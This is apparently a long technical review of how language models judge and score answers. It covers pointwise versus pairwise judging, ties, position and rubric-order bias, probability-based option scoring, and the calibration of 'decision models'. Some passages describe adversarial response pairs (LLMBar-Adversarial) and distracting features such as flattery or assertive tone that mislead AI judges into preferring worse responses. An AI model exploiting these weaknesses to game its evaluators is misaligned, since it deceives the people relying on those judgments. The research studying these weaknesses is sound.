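Researchers had asked models to rate options before scores out of 100 became common. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of getting an answer from a model, including a rating of each option on a five-point scale. The questions tested whether the models understood irony, metaphor, humour and four other aspects of language use, with 20 to 40 questions on each. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, text-davinci-002, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Google's FLAN-T5-XL.

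They did not simply take the rating the model would have written. They read its probability for each of the five ratings and calculated the average,

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5).

Suppose a model gives the ratings 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for one option, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for a second. The most probable rating is 4 for both, so the options would tie if the model wrote its most probable rating. The averages weighted by probability are 4.2 and 3.9, so the first option ranks higher. Frohmann and colleagues later used the same idea for their grades from 0 to 3.

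Tsvilodub and colleagues nevertheless advised against ratings, because they need extra computation for every option and showed no clear benefit in accuracy or in agreement with human answers. The test had favored ratings, since the researchers tried four wordings of the scale, such as "likely" and "plausible", and reported the best one for each model. Comparing the probabilities of the option labels gave the best and most stable results overall, although GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did slightly better when it wrote its answer freely.

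That advice comes from one small set of questions and four models that are now very old. But averaging the ratings should have made exact ties rare, so ties are unlikely to explain why the method did no better.

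## Scores and direct comparisons when a model judges candidate responses

Language models also grade whole responses written by other models. For example, a developer might have one model draft four replies to a customer and a second model, the judge, pick the one to send. Researchers call this best-of-*n* selection, where *n* is the number of candidates. Open-ended replies rarely have an answer key, so researchers check the judge's picks against reference labels, such as human preferences or scores from a stronger model.

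Pointwise judging applies isolated scoring to whole responses, so it can also produce ties. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two responses together and names the better one, sometimes with the option of declaring a tie. If the judge had a single stable ordering of the responses, both methods would pick the same winner, apart from ties.

### The same pairs judged both ways

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses both pointwise and pairwise. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and Llama models wrote the responses. For pointwise judging, GPT-5 gave each response a whole number from 0 to 100 without an explanation. For pairwise judging, it answered A, B or TIE and rated its confidence. Its instructions allowed a tie only if the two responses were "truly indistinguishable".

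| Measure | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8 | 3.9 |
| Agreement with the labels when the judge picked a winner | 75.2 | 81.1 |
| Agreement with ties counted as half right | 60.5 | 80.6 |
| Recovery | 21.1 | 61.2 |

Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random picking that the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks).

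If two responses have quality 0.9 and 0.7, a random pick averages 0.8. Picking the better one gives a recovery of 100%, picking the worse one gives −100%, and breaking a tie at random gives 0% on average. If every pair counts equally, recovery is twice the agreement in the third row, minus 100%. This formula gives 21.0% and 61.2%, almost exactly the published figures, so the last two rows seem to report the same result on different scales. If so, a mistake between two nearly equal responses lowers recovery as much as one between a good response and a bad one.

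Most of the improvement came from pairs with tied scores. The scores tied on 3,662 pairs where the labels favoured one response. Pairwise judging picked a winner on 97.9% of these pairs and was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This accounts for at least about 15 points of the 20-point rise in agreement. Accuracy on these pairs increased with the gap between the labels, from 66.3% for small gaps to 94.1% for large ones, so some responses with tied scores differed widely in quality.

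GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, but that alone need not cause so many ties. Landesberg calculated that, at a fixed level of noise, rounding a continuous scale to 20 levels lowers recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. A more likely cause is that judges give most responses the same few scores. In a public sample of 480 labelled responses to Chatbot Arena prompts, Sood (2026, *From Scores to Signs*) found that GPT-4.1 nano had given 61% of them exactly 0.85 out of 1.

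The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones, in which one response was deliberately unhelpful. These easy pairs raise the results for both methods but barely affect the comparison. If both methods got all 500 right, leaving out those pairs would lower the agreement in the third row to about 57% and 79%.

The labels are a bigger concern. Landesberg describes them only as stored scores from an earlier dataset. According to Sood, GPT-5 produced the labels in the related public sample. If it also labeled the 7,000 pairs, the study compares GPT-5 with its own earlier scores and provides little evidence about agreement with people.

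### Picking one response out of four

Selecting from four candidates is harder. In Landesberg's main test, on 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's pointwise scores picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick, and recovery was 21.0%. Two or more responses almost always tied for the top score. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels, which many developers would consider acceptable, but much of that correlation came from differences between prompts. Within prompts, it was only 0.27. A judge can agree with the labels overall by giving high scores to every answer to an easy prompt and low scores to every answer to a hard one, but this does not help it choose between answers to the same prompt.

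Pairwise judging appeared to help here too. On 3,741 prompts, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3% when Landesberg used a Borda count to combine the pairwise verdicts. Landesberg treats this result as exploratory because almost none of the prompts had verdicts on all six possible pairs of the four responses.

In a smaller test that ran all six comparisons and counted tokens, pairwise judging did worse than pointwise judging for both judges. The table gives recovery in per cent, and its last column shows pairwise judging limited to roughly the number of tokens pointwise judging used.

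| Judge | Prompts | Pointwise | Pairwise, all six pairs | Pairwise, same token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2 | 12.3 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8 | 68.6 | 73.2 |

The six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens as the four separate scores. Token use also grows quickly with the number of responses, because *n* responses form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten responses.

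These samples are small, and it is unclear why GPT-5's pointwise recovery was 79.8% on these 40 prompts but 21.0% in the main test. Chance differences between prompts seem unlikely to explain such a gap, so the setup or the labels may also have differed. The test shows that the gain on pairs does not always carry over to larger sets, but it is too weak to show that pointwise judging is generally better for four candidates.

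Averaging several scores for each response can also break ties, without comparing responses directly. On 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores per response instead of using one. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the share of correct picks rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. A low tie rate is therefore not good evidence of a better judge.

Some judges also give more informative scores than others. In another test on a shared sample of 500 prompts, with pointwise scores, GPT-5.2 tied on only 24.8% of pairs and had a recovery of 69.4%. Four other judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, tied on 55% to 61% of pairs and had recoveries between 18.6% and 47.7%.

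### How direct comparison can mislead a judge

Pairwise judging turns many of the ties that scoring produces into correct choices, but it turns some into errors. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five judges on 403 pairs in which only one response used information about the user appropriately. When the judges scored each response from 1 to 5, the right one scored higher in 63.0% of cases and tied in 35.9%, so the wrong one scored higher in only about 1%. Pairwise judging was right in 89.0% of cases and wrong in the other 11%. It was still more accurate overall, since scoring is 81% accurate if each tie counts as half right. But a developer who wanted to avoid choosing a bad response, and could send ties to a person, might prefer scores.

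The errors are more serious when one response is written to look better than it is. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on ordinary and misleading pairs of responses. For the ordinary pairs, it used 1,131 human judgements from MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts with responses from several models. The misleading pairs were 319 from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which the worse response is polished but does not follow the instruction. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

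| Judge | MT-Bench, pointwise | MT-Bench, pairwise | LLMBar, pointwise | LLMBar, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

For these four judges, pairwise judging was better on ordinary pairs and worse on misleading ones. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with pairwise judging on both. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy of 36.1% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have systematically preferred the polished responses. The stronger models lost less accuracy, only 1.9 points for GPT-4o. All of these judges date from 2023 or 2024, so the effect may be smaller in current ones.

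For pointwise judging, Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted average scores, which rarely tie, on LLMBar and the scores the model wrote on MT-Bench. Ties may therefore be part of the reason pointwise judging did badly on MT-Bench, and the misleading responses may not fully explain the reversal between the datasets.

Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts on LLMBar. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the worse response and then chosen that response anyway. This suggests that many of the errors arose when the judge weighed the responses against each other. To reduce these errors, they had the judge write a separate assessment of each response before comparing them. On the misleading pairs, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1% and GPT-4o's from 85.9% to 86.2%. On MT-Bench, it lowered GPT-4o mini's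 accuracy by about 3 points and left GPT-4o's almost unchanged.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness when they added distracting features to responses, such as an assertive tone, extra length or flattery. These changed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on scores. Coarse scores may account for part of the difference, because a small change in the judge's assessment can reverse a close comparison but leave a rounded score the same.

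The order of the two responses also matters. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Showing every pair in both orders balances this out, at twice the cost. With that precaution, pairwise judging ranked whole systems much more reliably than scores did. Anand measured this with a standard formula from educational testing. With a single judge and an unlimited number of questions, the highest possible reliability is

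σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)).

The first variance measures how much the systems differ, and the second measures how much judges disagree about which systems are better. Adding questions cannot reduce that disagreement. With pointwise scores on MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges and 0.80 for the six current ones. With pairwise judging of 11 systems, it was 0.99. But the limit measures agreement between judges. If they all favoured polished responses, they would agree while making the same mistakes.

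### Winners without a clear difference in quality

A judge may also pick a winner when two responses are almost equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) selected 29 pairs of good responses that were close in quality. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compared each pair 50 times and scored each response 50 times, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common verdict for that pair. For 8 of the 29 pairs, the figure was above 20% for each judge. The two responses in a pair had nearly equal average scores, with a mean gap of 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini on a scale from 1 to 10.

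Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging amplifies quality differences that do not exist, but the results support only a weaker claim. The prompt allowed ties, so the judges did not have to choose. Individual scores varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so two averages of 50 scores would typically differ by about 0.1 points by chance. The measured gaps are larger, so at least some pairs had a small but repeatable difference in score.

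GPT-4o mini also gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 pairs, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 10. Without human labels, we can't tell whether these stable preferences reflected quality or a bias such as favoring longer answers. When Yagubyan reworded the comparison prompt for ten of the questions, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Setting the temperature to zero reduced disagreement between runs to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. A single verdict on a close pair is therefore weak evidence, even if the judge has some preference.

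A test outside response judging shows the effect of forced choice more directly. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the value of saving lives in different countries. Its answers on a four-point scale without a neutral option produced a ranking of 11 countries, but on a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair. Because developers train models to treat lives as equal, GPT-4o may have chosen the neutral option despite a slight leaning, but the forced answers still greatly overstate any preference it would express freely.

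### When a tie is the right answer

A tie is correct when the responses are equal on what the evaluation is meant to measure, but it loses information when one response is better and the judge could have identified it. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built pairs of each kind and had people check samples of them.

In some pairs, both responses had the same content but one also displayed citations, so the correct verdict was a tie. On pairs made from a set of factual questions, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Stricter instructions to ignore citations largely removed this preference.

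The same instructions also led judges to declare ties when one response was better. In another set of pairs, both responses gave the correct final answer, but the response with citations had a missing or weakened reasoning step. Two annotators both preferred the complete response in 91 of 100 pairs. As the instructions became stricter, the judges rated more of these pairs as ties. They still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one final answer was wrong, so a test with only obvious errors would not have revealed the problem. Zhao, Wang and Chen largely avoided it by removing the citations in a first request and comparing the responses in a second. The judges then chose the complete response in 96.5% to 100% of cases.

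By a rough count from Landesberg's figures, the scores tied on about 4,190 of the 7,000 pairs. The labels rated one response higher in 3,662 of these, so by the labels, about seven in eight score ties lost information and the other 520 or so were correct. When the model compared responses directly, it declared only about 270 ties, and about 80 of those were on pairs where the scores had tied but the labels differed. It must therefore have picked a winner on at least 330 of the 520 pairs where both the scores and the labels were tied. The labels are scores too, so responses with equal labels may still differ in quality. Direct comparison probably recovered many real differences, but also reported some that didn't exist.

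When a judge picks a winner between two equally good responses, the choice does no harm in best-of-*n* selection, because either response will do. But it can do harm in a leaderboard that counts wins. If the judge settles equal pairs by length or position, whichever system's responses have the favored length or position will build up a lead. An evaluator comparing systems should therefore let the judge declare ties, show each pair in both orders, and treat a verdict that reverses with the order as a tie.

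Score ties are also more common when two responses come from similar systems. In Sood's sample, GPT-4.1 nano's scores tied on 12 of 14 pairs from a system and its duplicate, 9 of 15 from systems with different instructions, and 2 of 20 where one system was deliberately unhelpful. The sample is small, but it suggests that a tie is some evidence that the responses are close. An evaluator could use scores to decide the pairs where they differ and directly compare only the tied responses.

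### Choosing a score from a rubric

Pointwise judging removes the effect of response order, but the order of the score levels can also affect the score. Many judges use a rubric that describes what each score means, and pick the level that best fits the response. This makes the task a multiple-choice question with the score levels as options.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order in which a rubric lists its score levels affects which level a judge picks. They gave six open-weight judges a five-level rubric in ten different orders, arranged so that each level appeared twice in every position. Without position bias, a judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the first listed level 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 27.8% of the time and the last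 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B spread its picks almost evenly across the positions.

The order also affected which response won. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses per prompt twice, first by their average score over the ten orders and then by their average over ten runs with the usual order from 1 to 5. The two rankings had different top responses on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Position bias may not be the only cause. At temperature zero, ten runs with one order give nearly the same whole number each time, so responses often tie. Averaging over different orders gives fractional scores that can break these ties. That would help explain why the winner changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had very little position bias.

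When a rubric prompt asks for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence and relevance, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the levels made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the position bias by about a third. Averaging over several orders also brought the scores closer to human ratings, mainly for judges with strong bias. Averaging over three orders gave about 70% of the improvement that ten orders gave, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

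## Reading option probabilities from a model instead of asking for scores

An evaluator can compute scores from a model's token probabilities instead of having the model write them. There are several ways to do this, and the highest-scoring option for a question can depend on which one is used.

### Labels, full texts and statements

The simplest method is the one Hendrycks and colleagues used on MMLU, reading the probability of each label after a prompt that shows all the options. Other tokens could also come next, so the evaluator divides by the total for all *K* labels:

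score(*j*) = P(label *j* | prompt) / [P(label 1 | prompt) + … + P(label *K* | prompt)].

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, call the total in the denominator the answer mass and check it before accuracy. A low answer mass means the model was about to write something other than a label. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a prompt that ended one marker too early gave an answer mass of 0.000, yet the most probable labels still looked like plausible answers.

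The second method uses the full text of each option. For an option made of the tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the probability is a product:

P(option | prompt) = P(*w*₁ | prompt) × P(*w*₂ | prompt, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | prompt, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

Each extra token multiplies an option's probability by a number below 1, so this method favours short options. The usual length correction for an option with *n* tokens takes the *n*th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

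The third method turns each option into a statement, such as "The main cause of ocean tides is wind", and gives the model only that statement, without the question or the other options. The evaluator computes its perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × [log P(*x*₁) + log P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log P(*x*_N | *x*₁, …, *x*_N₋₁)]),

where *x*₁ to *x*_N are the tokens of the statement. This is 1 divided by the average probability per token, so the statement with the lowest perplexity wins.

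In an invented example, the question is "What is the main cause of ocean tides?" and the gold answer is B. If the five tokens of option B have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.039, and the fifth root of that product is 0.52.

| Option | Tokens | Label | Full text | Full text, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) wind | 1 | 0.04 | **0.050** | 0.05 |
| (B) the gravity of the Moon | 5 | **0.90** | 0.039 | 0.52 |
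| (C) the movement of the Earth around the Sun | 8 | 0.06 | 0.007 | **0.54** |

Each method picks a different option. Uncorrected text probability picks "wind" because that option is short. The length correction overcorrects and picks C, because most of the words in C are easy to predict once the phrase has begun. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so scoring statements by perplexity has the same weakness.

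In a 2024 test of language understanding, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared scoring options by their labels with scoring them by their full text. They tried five versions of the text score, including some corrected for length and some corrected for how probable an option is without the question. The second correction helps with an option like "wind", which may score well only because it is a common word. Labels still did better than the text scores for every model except GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models.

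### Statement likelihood barely improves with model size

A much larger comparison suggests that the prompt's contents matter more than whether the evaluator reads probabilities or has the model write an answer. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues tested 95 open-weight models, with about 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 questions from ten multiple-choice datasets, including ARC, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA.

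Each model answered every question in two ways. In the prompted test, it received the question and options and replied with a letter at temperature zero. In the statement test, it received one statement per option, and the statement with the lowest perplexity counted as its answer. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote the statements. In a sample of 900, two model judges found that 99% kept the meaning of the original question and answer.

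Prompted accuracy rose steeply with model size. Statement accuracy rose slowly within a fairly narrow range and levelled off well below the best prompted results. Small models often did much better with statements, while large models did much better with prompts. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, hardly affected statement accuracy, but tuned models began to do better with prompts than with statements at a smaller size.

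Bondielli and colleagues also ran a control on 51 of the models. They showed the question with all its options, as in the prompted test, but computed the perplexity of each option's text instead of reading the model's reply. Accuracy now rose with model size about as steeply as under prompting (the slopes did not differ significantly, p = 0.58). The correlation between the two sets of accuracies was only 0.54, so the two methods can still give quite different accuracies for the same model.

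Poor formatting can explain only part of the steep rise in accuracy. Small models may fail the prompted test because they don't reply with a single readable letter, but accuracy also rose in the control, which doesn't need a readable reply.

Bondielli and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference between two abilities. A model may give the correct statement a slightly higher likelihood but be unable to use that difference to answer correctly when asked. They think instruction tuning mainly improves the second ability and changes the likelihoods much less. They leave open the possibility that prompted gains partly reflect knowledge.

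Another possibility is that statement likelihood is a poor measure of what large models know. A larger model predicts ordinary English better, which lowers the perplexity of true and false statements alike. For most models, the average perplexity gap between the two best-scoring statements was close to zero, so small differences in wording could decide the answer. Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge that wording affects the scores and leave correcting for each option's fluency to later work. They also left out reasoning and closed models, and could not separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training data.

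The missing options probably do not fully explain the slow growth. In Hanna and Feng's test, two strong models were about as accurate with isolated scoring as with single selection. The models could analyse the question first, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a strong model can judge an isolated option well when prompted to do so. Measuring the likelihood of a bare statement does not prompt the model to judge it.

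### Models built to return probabilities

Decision models return option probabilities as their normal output. TypeSafe, an AI company, released the first well-known one, Jev, in September 2026. Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions soon followed. For a choice question, the probabilities add up to 1, and the most probable option counts as the answer.

The best decision models are nearly as accurate as generative models on some tasks and clearly less accurate on others. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues ran 13 decision models and 15 generative configurations on the 1,273 questions of the MedQA test set (*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, 2026).

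| Model | Accuracy (%) | Cost per 1,000 questions (US$) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning | 96.9 | 0.855 | 2.51 |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning | 94.2 | 0.075 | 2.53 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1 | 0.037 | 0.34 |
| Liquid d1 | 88.4 | 0.012 | 0.38 |
| Jev | 88.3 | 0.026 | 0.33 |

GPT-6 Luna Decisions was 5.1 points less accurate than GPT-6 Luna. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer format, because GPT-6 Luna, the generative version, could reason first, and Freyer and colleagues could not establish whether the two share the same underlying model. Reasoning alone can make a larger difference on these questions. Kimi K2.5, a generative model, scored 94.5% with reasoning and 85.0% without it. Its score without reasoning was lower than those of all three decision models in the table.

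The gap may also depend on the kind of question. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Luna Decisions was 1.7 points behind GPT-6 Sol with reasoning on specialist exam questions, but 13.5 points behind on 52 diagnostic cases. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) reports a small difference when models judged customer-service responses and workflows, with average agreement scores of 0.53 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions and 0.56 for GPT-6 Luna.

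In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on MMLU, and it scored 91.8%. They gave the same requests to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, read the probabilities of its labels without letting it reason, and got 81.7%. They treat Jev's result with caution because it did better on subjects that need calculation (94.3%) than on the others (91.3%), although TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness and Qwen did worse on them. They think the most plausible explanation is that Jev had seen MMLU questions in training, but they could not confirm this.

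### Ranking well and being calibrated

TypeSafe and Liquid AI also promote their models' probabilities as calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by probability and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average probability|.

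Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 60 answers, 80% of which are right, and 0.6 to another 40, 60% of which are right. The first group is off by 10 points and the second by none, so the average error across all 100 answers is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points.

Calibration is separate from ranking. In the tides example, the label probabilities were 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Taking the square root of each and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. The order doesn't change, so neither does accuracy, but the model appears far less certain. This adjustment is called temperature scaling. Zhang and colleagues fitted its strength on labelled examples and reduced the average calibration error of eleven ordinary models from 22.3 to 8.8 points on a task of sorting banking requests.

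In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and calibration on 10,938 questions from many fields. The generative models in this test wrote out their probabilities.

| Model | Probabilities | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Returned directly | 78.4 | 5.3 |
| SII-Decision-27B | Returned directly | 79.2 | 1.5 |
| Kev-0.8B | Returned directly | 49.6 | 4.3 |
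| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | Written | 80.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | Written | 73.8 | 17.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, with reasoning | Written | 80.4 | 7.8 |

Several decision models were better calibrated than every generative model, but none of these was more accurate than the best generative model. Kev-0.8B has a low calibration error even though it gets half the questions wrong, because it gives its answers suitably low probabilities.

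Much of this advantage may come from reading the probabilities directly instead of having the model write them. Deußer and colleagues read Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities from its labels and found an average calibration error of 7.5 points over 33 datasets, almost the same as Jev's 7.4. Duan and colleagues built SII-Decision-27B by training the same Qwen model to immediately give the probabilities it would reach after reasoning. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports that an open model's own output probabilities were better calibrated than Jev's. The size of the advantage also depends on the task. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the calibration error on democracy indicators was 5.7 points for Jev and 39.0 for GPT-6 Luna, but the two had similar errors on survey data.

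The same probability can correspond to different accuracy in different models. On MedQA, Jev gave 877 answers a probability of at least 0.90, with an average of 0.982, and 98.3% of them were correct. Another decision model, Solar Decide, gave 1,017 answers a probability of at least 0.90, with nearly the same average, but only 89.2% were correct. Accepting every answer with a probability of at least 0.90 would therefore produce about six times the error rate with Solar Decide as with Jev. Jev's probabilities also varied between runs. It chose the same answer in all three runs on 98% of the questions, but all four option probabilities stayed the same on only 45%.

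Good calibration on exam questions does not carry over to questions about chance. Duan and colleagues wrote 100 problems in which a hidden label could be A, B, C or D, and the true probabilities could be calculated exactly from the numbers in the prompt. Jev picked the most likely label every time, but it gave that label an average probability of 89%, when the true figure was 36%. Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote out its probabilities without reasoning, was off by about 3 points on average.

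This is compatible with Jev's low calibration error elsewhere. An exam question has one correct answer, and a model that reliably identifies it can justifiably give it a probability of 98%. In the chance problems, nobody could be right more than about 36% of the time, so the same strong preference for one option produces a large error. This error is hard to see on a benchmark with one correct answer per question.

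*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertain events in a more realistic form. It simulated cases such as loan applications, in which the exact chance of default was known but hidden from the model, and compared eight decision models with eight generative ones. A generative model had the lowest average error in each of the three settings. Decision models were usually better value, producing ten of the fourteen results that no cheaper model matched for accuracy.

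### When several options are correct

Probabilities that add up to 1 are harder to interpret when a question has several correct answers. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot tested Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions on three such tasks in October 2026. The models had to choose the software tools needed for a request (MetaTool), the passages that support an answer (HotpotQA) or the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state had violated (ECtHR).

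One HotpotQA question asks whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. Of the ten passages, one gives Rubin's date of birth and another gives Sharapova's, and both are needed to answer. All three models assigned a probability of at least 0.93 to Rubin's passage and at most 0.07 to Sharapova's, although the instruction was to choose every supporting passage. An even split between the two would have been 0.50 each.

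This was typical. On average, the most probable correct option was 55 to 74 points above the least probable correct option. The models still ranked all the correct options above all the wrong ones in 52% to 85% of the lists. Even among those lists, 28% to 50% had a correct option with a probability below 1/*n*, the share each of *n* options would get from an even split.

A low probability therefore often meant that another correct option was more probable. Munot checked this by removing the most probable correct option and asking again. The average probability of the next correct option rose from 0.11–0.19 to 0.53–0.71.

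Correct options can differ in relevance, which might justify some of the gap. To rule this out, Munot presented five identical copies of one correct option, distinguished only by random codes. Each list appeared in five orders, so that every copy occupied every position once. An unbiased model would give each copy a probability of 0.20. The next table shows the average gap between the most and least probable copies, and how often the model chose the copy listed first. The last two columns come from a different test, described below.

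| Model and task | Gap between copies (points) | First copy chosen (%) | Exact set, one list (%) | Exact set, yes/no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, MetaTool | 18 | 36 | 57 | 31 |
| Jev, HotpotQA | 26 | 66 | 62 | 29 |
| Jev, ECtHR | 17 | 10 | 52 | 44 |
| Liquid d1, MetaTool | 77 | 98 | 46 | 38 |
| Liquid d1, HotpotQA | 69 | 98 | 64 | 27 |
| Liquid d1, ECtHR | 37 | 97 | 48 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions, MetaTool | 79 | 98 | 34 | 24 |
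| GPT-6 Luna Decisions, HotpotQA | 75 | 98 | 49 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions, ECtHR | 51 | 76 | 54 | 38 |

Liquid d1 almost always chose the first copy. Jev chose more evenly, though on ECtHR it chose the last copy 56% of the time. These preferences would not lower accuracy under single selection, because every copy is correct, but they mean that an option's probability can be low for reasons unrelated to its content. An ordinary accuracy test can miss this problem. When only one tool was correct, moving it from first to tenth place changed Liquid d1's accuracy by just 4 points.

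The last two columns show how often the options above a cutoff were exactly the right set, using the best cutoff for each combination of model and task. The probabilities came either from one list or from separate yes/no questions, which removed the requirement that they add up to 1.

The separate questions did better only for Liquid d1 on ECtHR, and their results depend on the wording. In the tennis example, when asked whether each passage supports the answer, Jev gave "yes" a probability of 0.31 for Rubin's passage and 0.14 for Sharapova's. When asked whether each passage has information that answers part of the question, Jev gave 0.63 and 0.52. The second wording fits better because neither passage is enough by itself.

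The yes/no probabilities also looked better calibrated than they were. Their calibration error was 3 to 9 points overall, but many of the answers were easy rejections with a probability below 0.1. Excluding those answers raised the error to 8 to 18 points.

The best cutoffs for the lists were between 0.02 and 0.08, far below the example cutoff of 0.25 in TypeSafe's documentation. When Deußer and colleagues asked Jev yes/no questions about 28 emotions that a text might express, Jev answered yes too often, and the best cutoffs were much higher, with a median of 0.86. Choosing cutoffs on 1,000 labelled examples raised Jev's F1 score for finding unfair clauses in contracts from 0.50 to 0.75. F1 penalises both missed clauses and false alarms.

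Poorly calibrated probabilities can still be useful without tuning. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) found that none of the models it tested gave relevance probabilities calibrated against human judgments of search results. But when the researchers used Jev's probabilities to decide how many results to keep for each query, the F1 score was 0.638, about the same as with a tuned cutoff (0.630) and well above the 0.506 from always keeping ten.

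## Reasoning, answer extraction and option order as causes of the gap

A model that writes its answer can reason first, and the evaluator may extract the wrong answer from its text. Neither can happen when the model only returns option probabilities. A gap in accuracy between choosing, ranking and scoring can come from how much the model reasons before answering, how the evaluator extracts the answer, or how the order of the options affects the model. Any of these can produce a gap of several points even if the format itself has no effect.

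### Reasoning before the answer

A language model computes each new token from all the text before it, so an analysis written before the answer can improve the answer. A format that makes the model discuss every option first may therefore improve accuracy. The lower places in a ranked list without discussion cannot improve the top choice, because the model writes them after it, and scores alone contain little reasoning.

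Hanna and Feng measured the effect of reasoning within one format. They gave four models the usual single-selection prompt, which asks for only a letter, and a version that asks for brief step-by-step reasoning first. The table gives accuracy in per cent and gains in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU, letter only | MMLU, reasoning first | Gain on MMLU | Gain on ARC | Gain on MMLU, options hidden |
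|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 89.1 | +7.3 | +0.3 | +4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 86.8 | +2.3 | −0.3 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 75.3 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 65.6 | +6.5 | +6.4 | +0.3 |

The MMLU gains for GPT-4.1 mini and Llama are larger than the average 5.3-point gap that Zhao and colleagues found between choosing and ranking. If one of their prompts left room for reasoning and another did not, that difference alone could explain a gap of this size, including GPT-4o's unusual gain.

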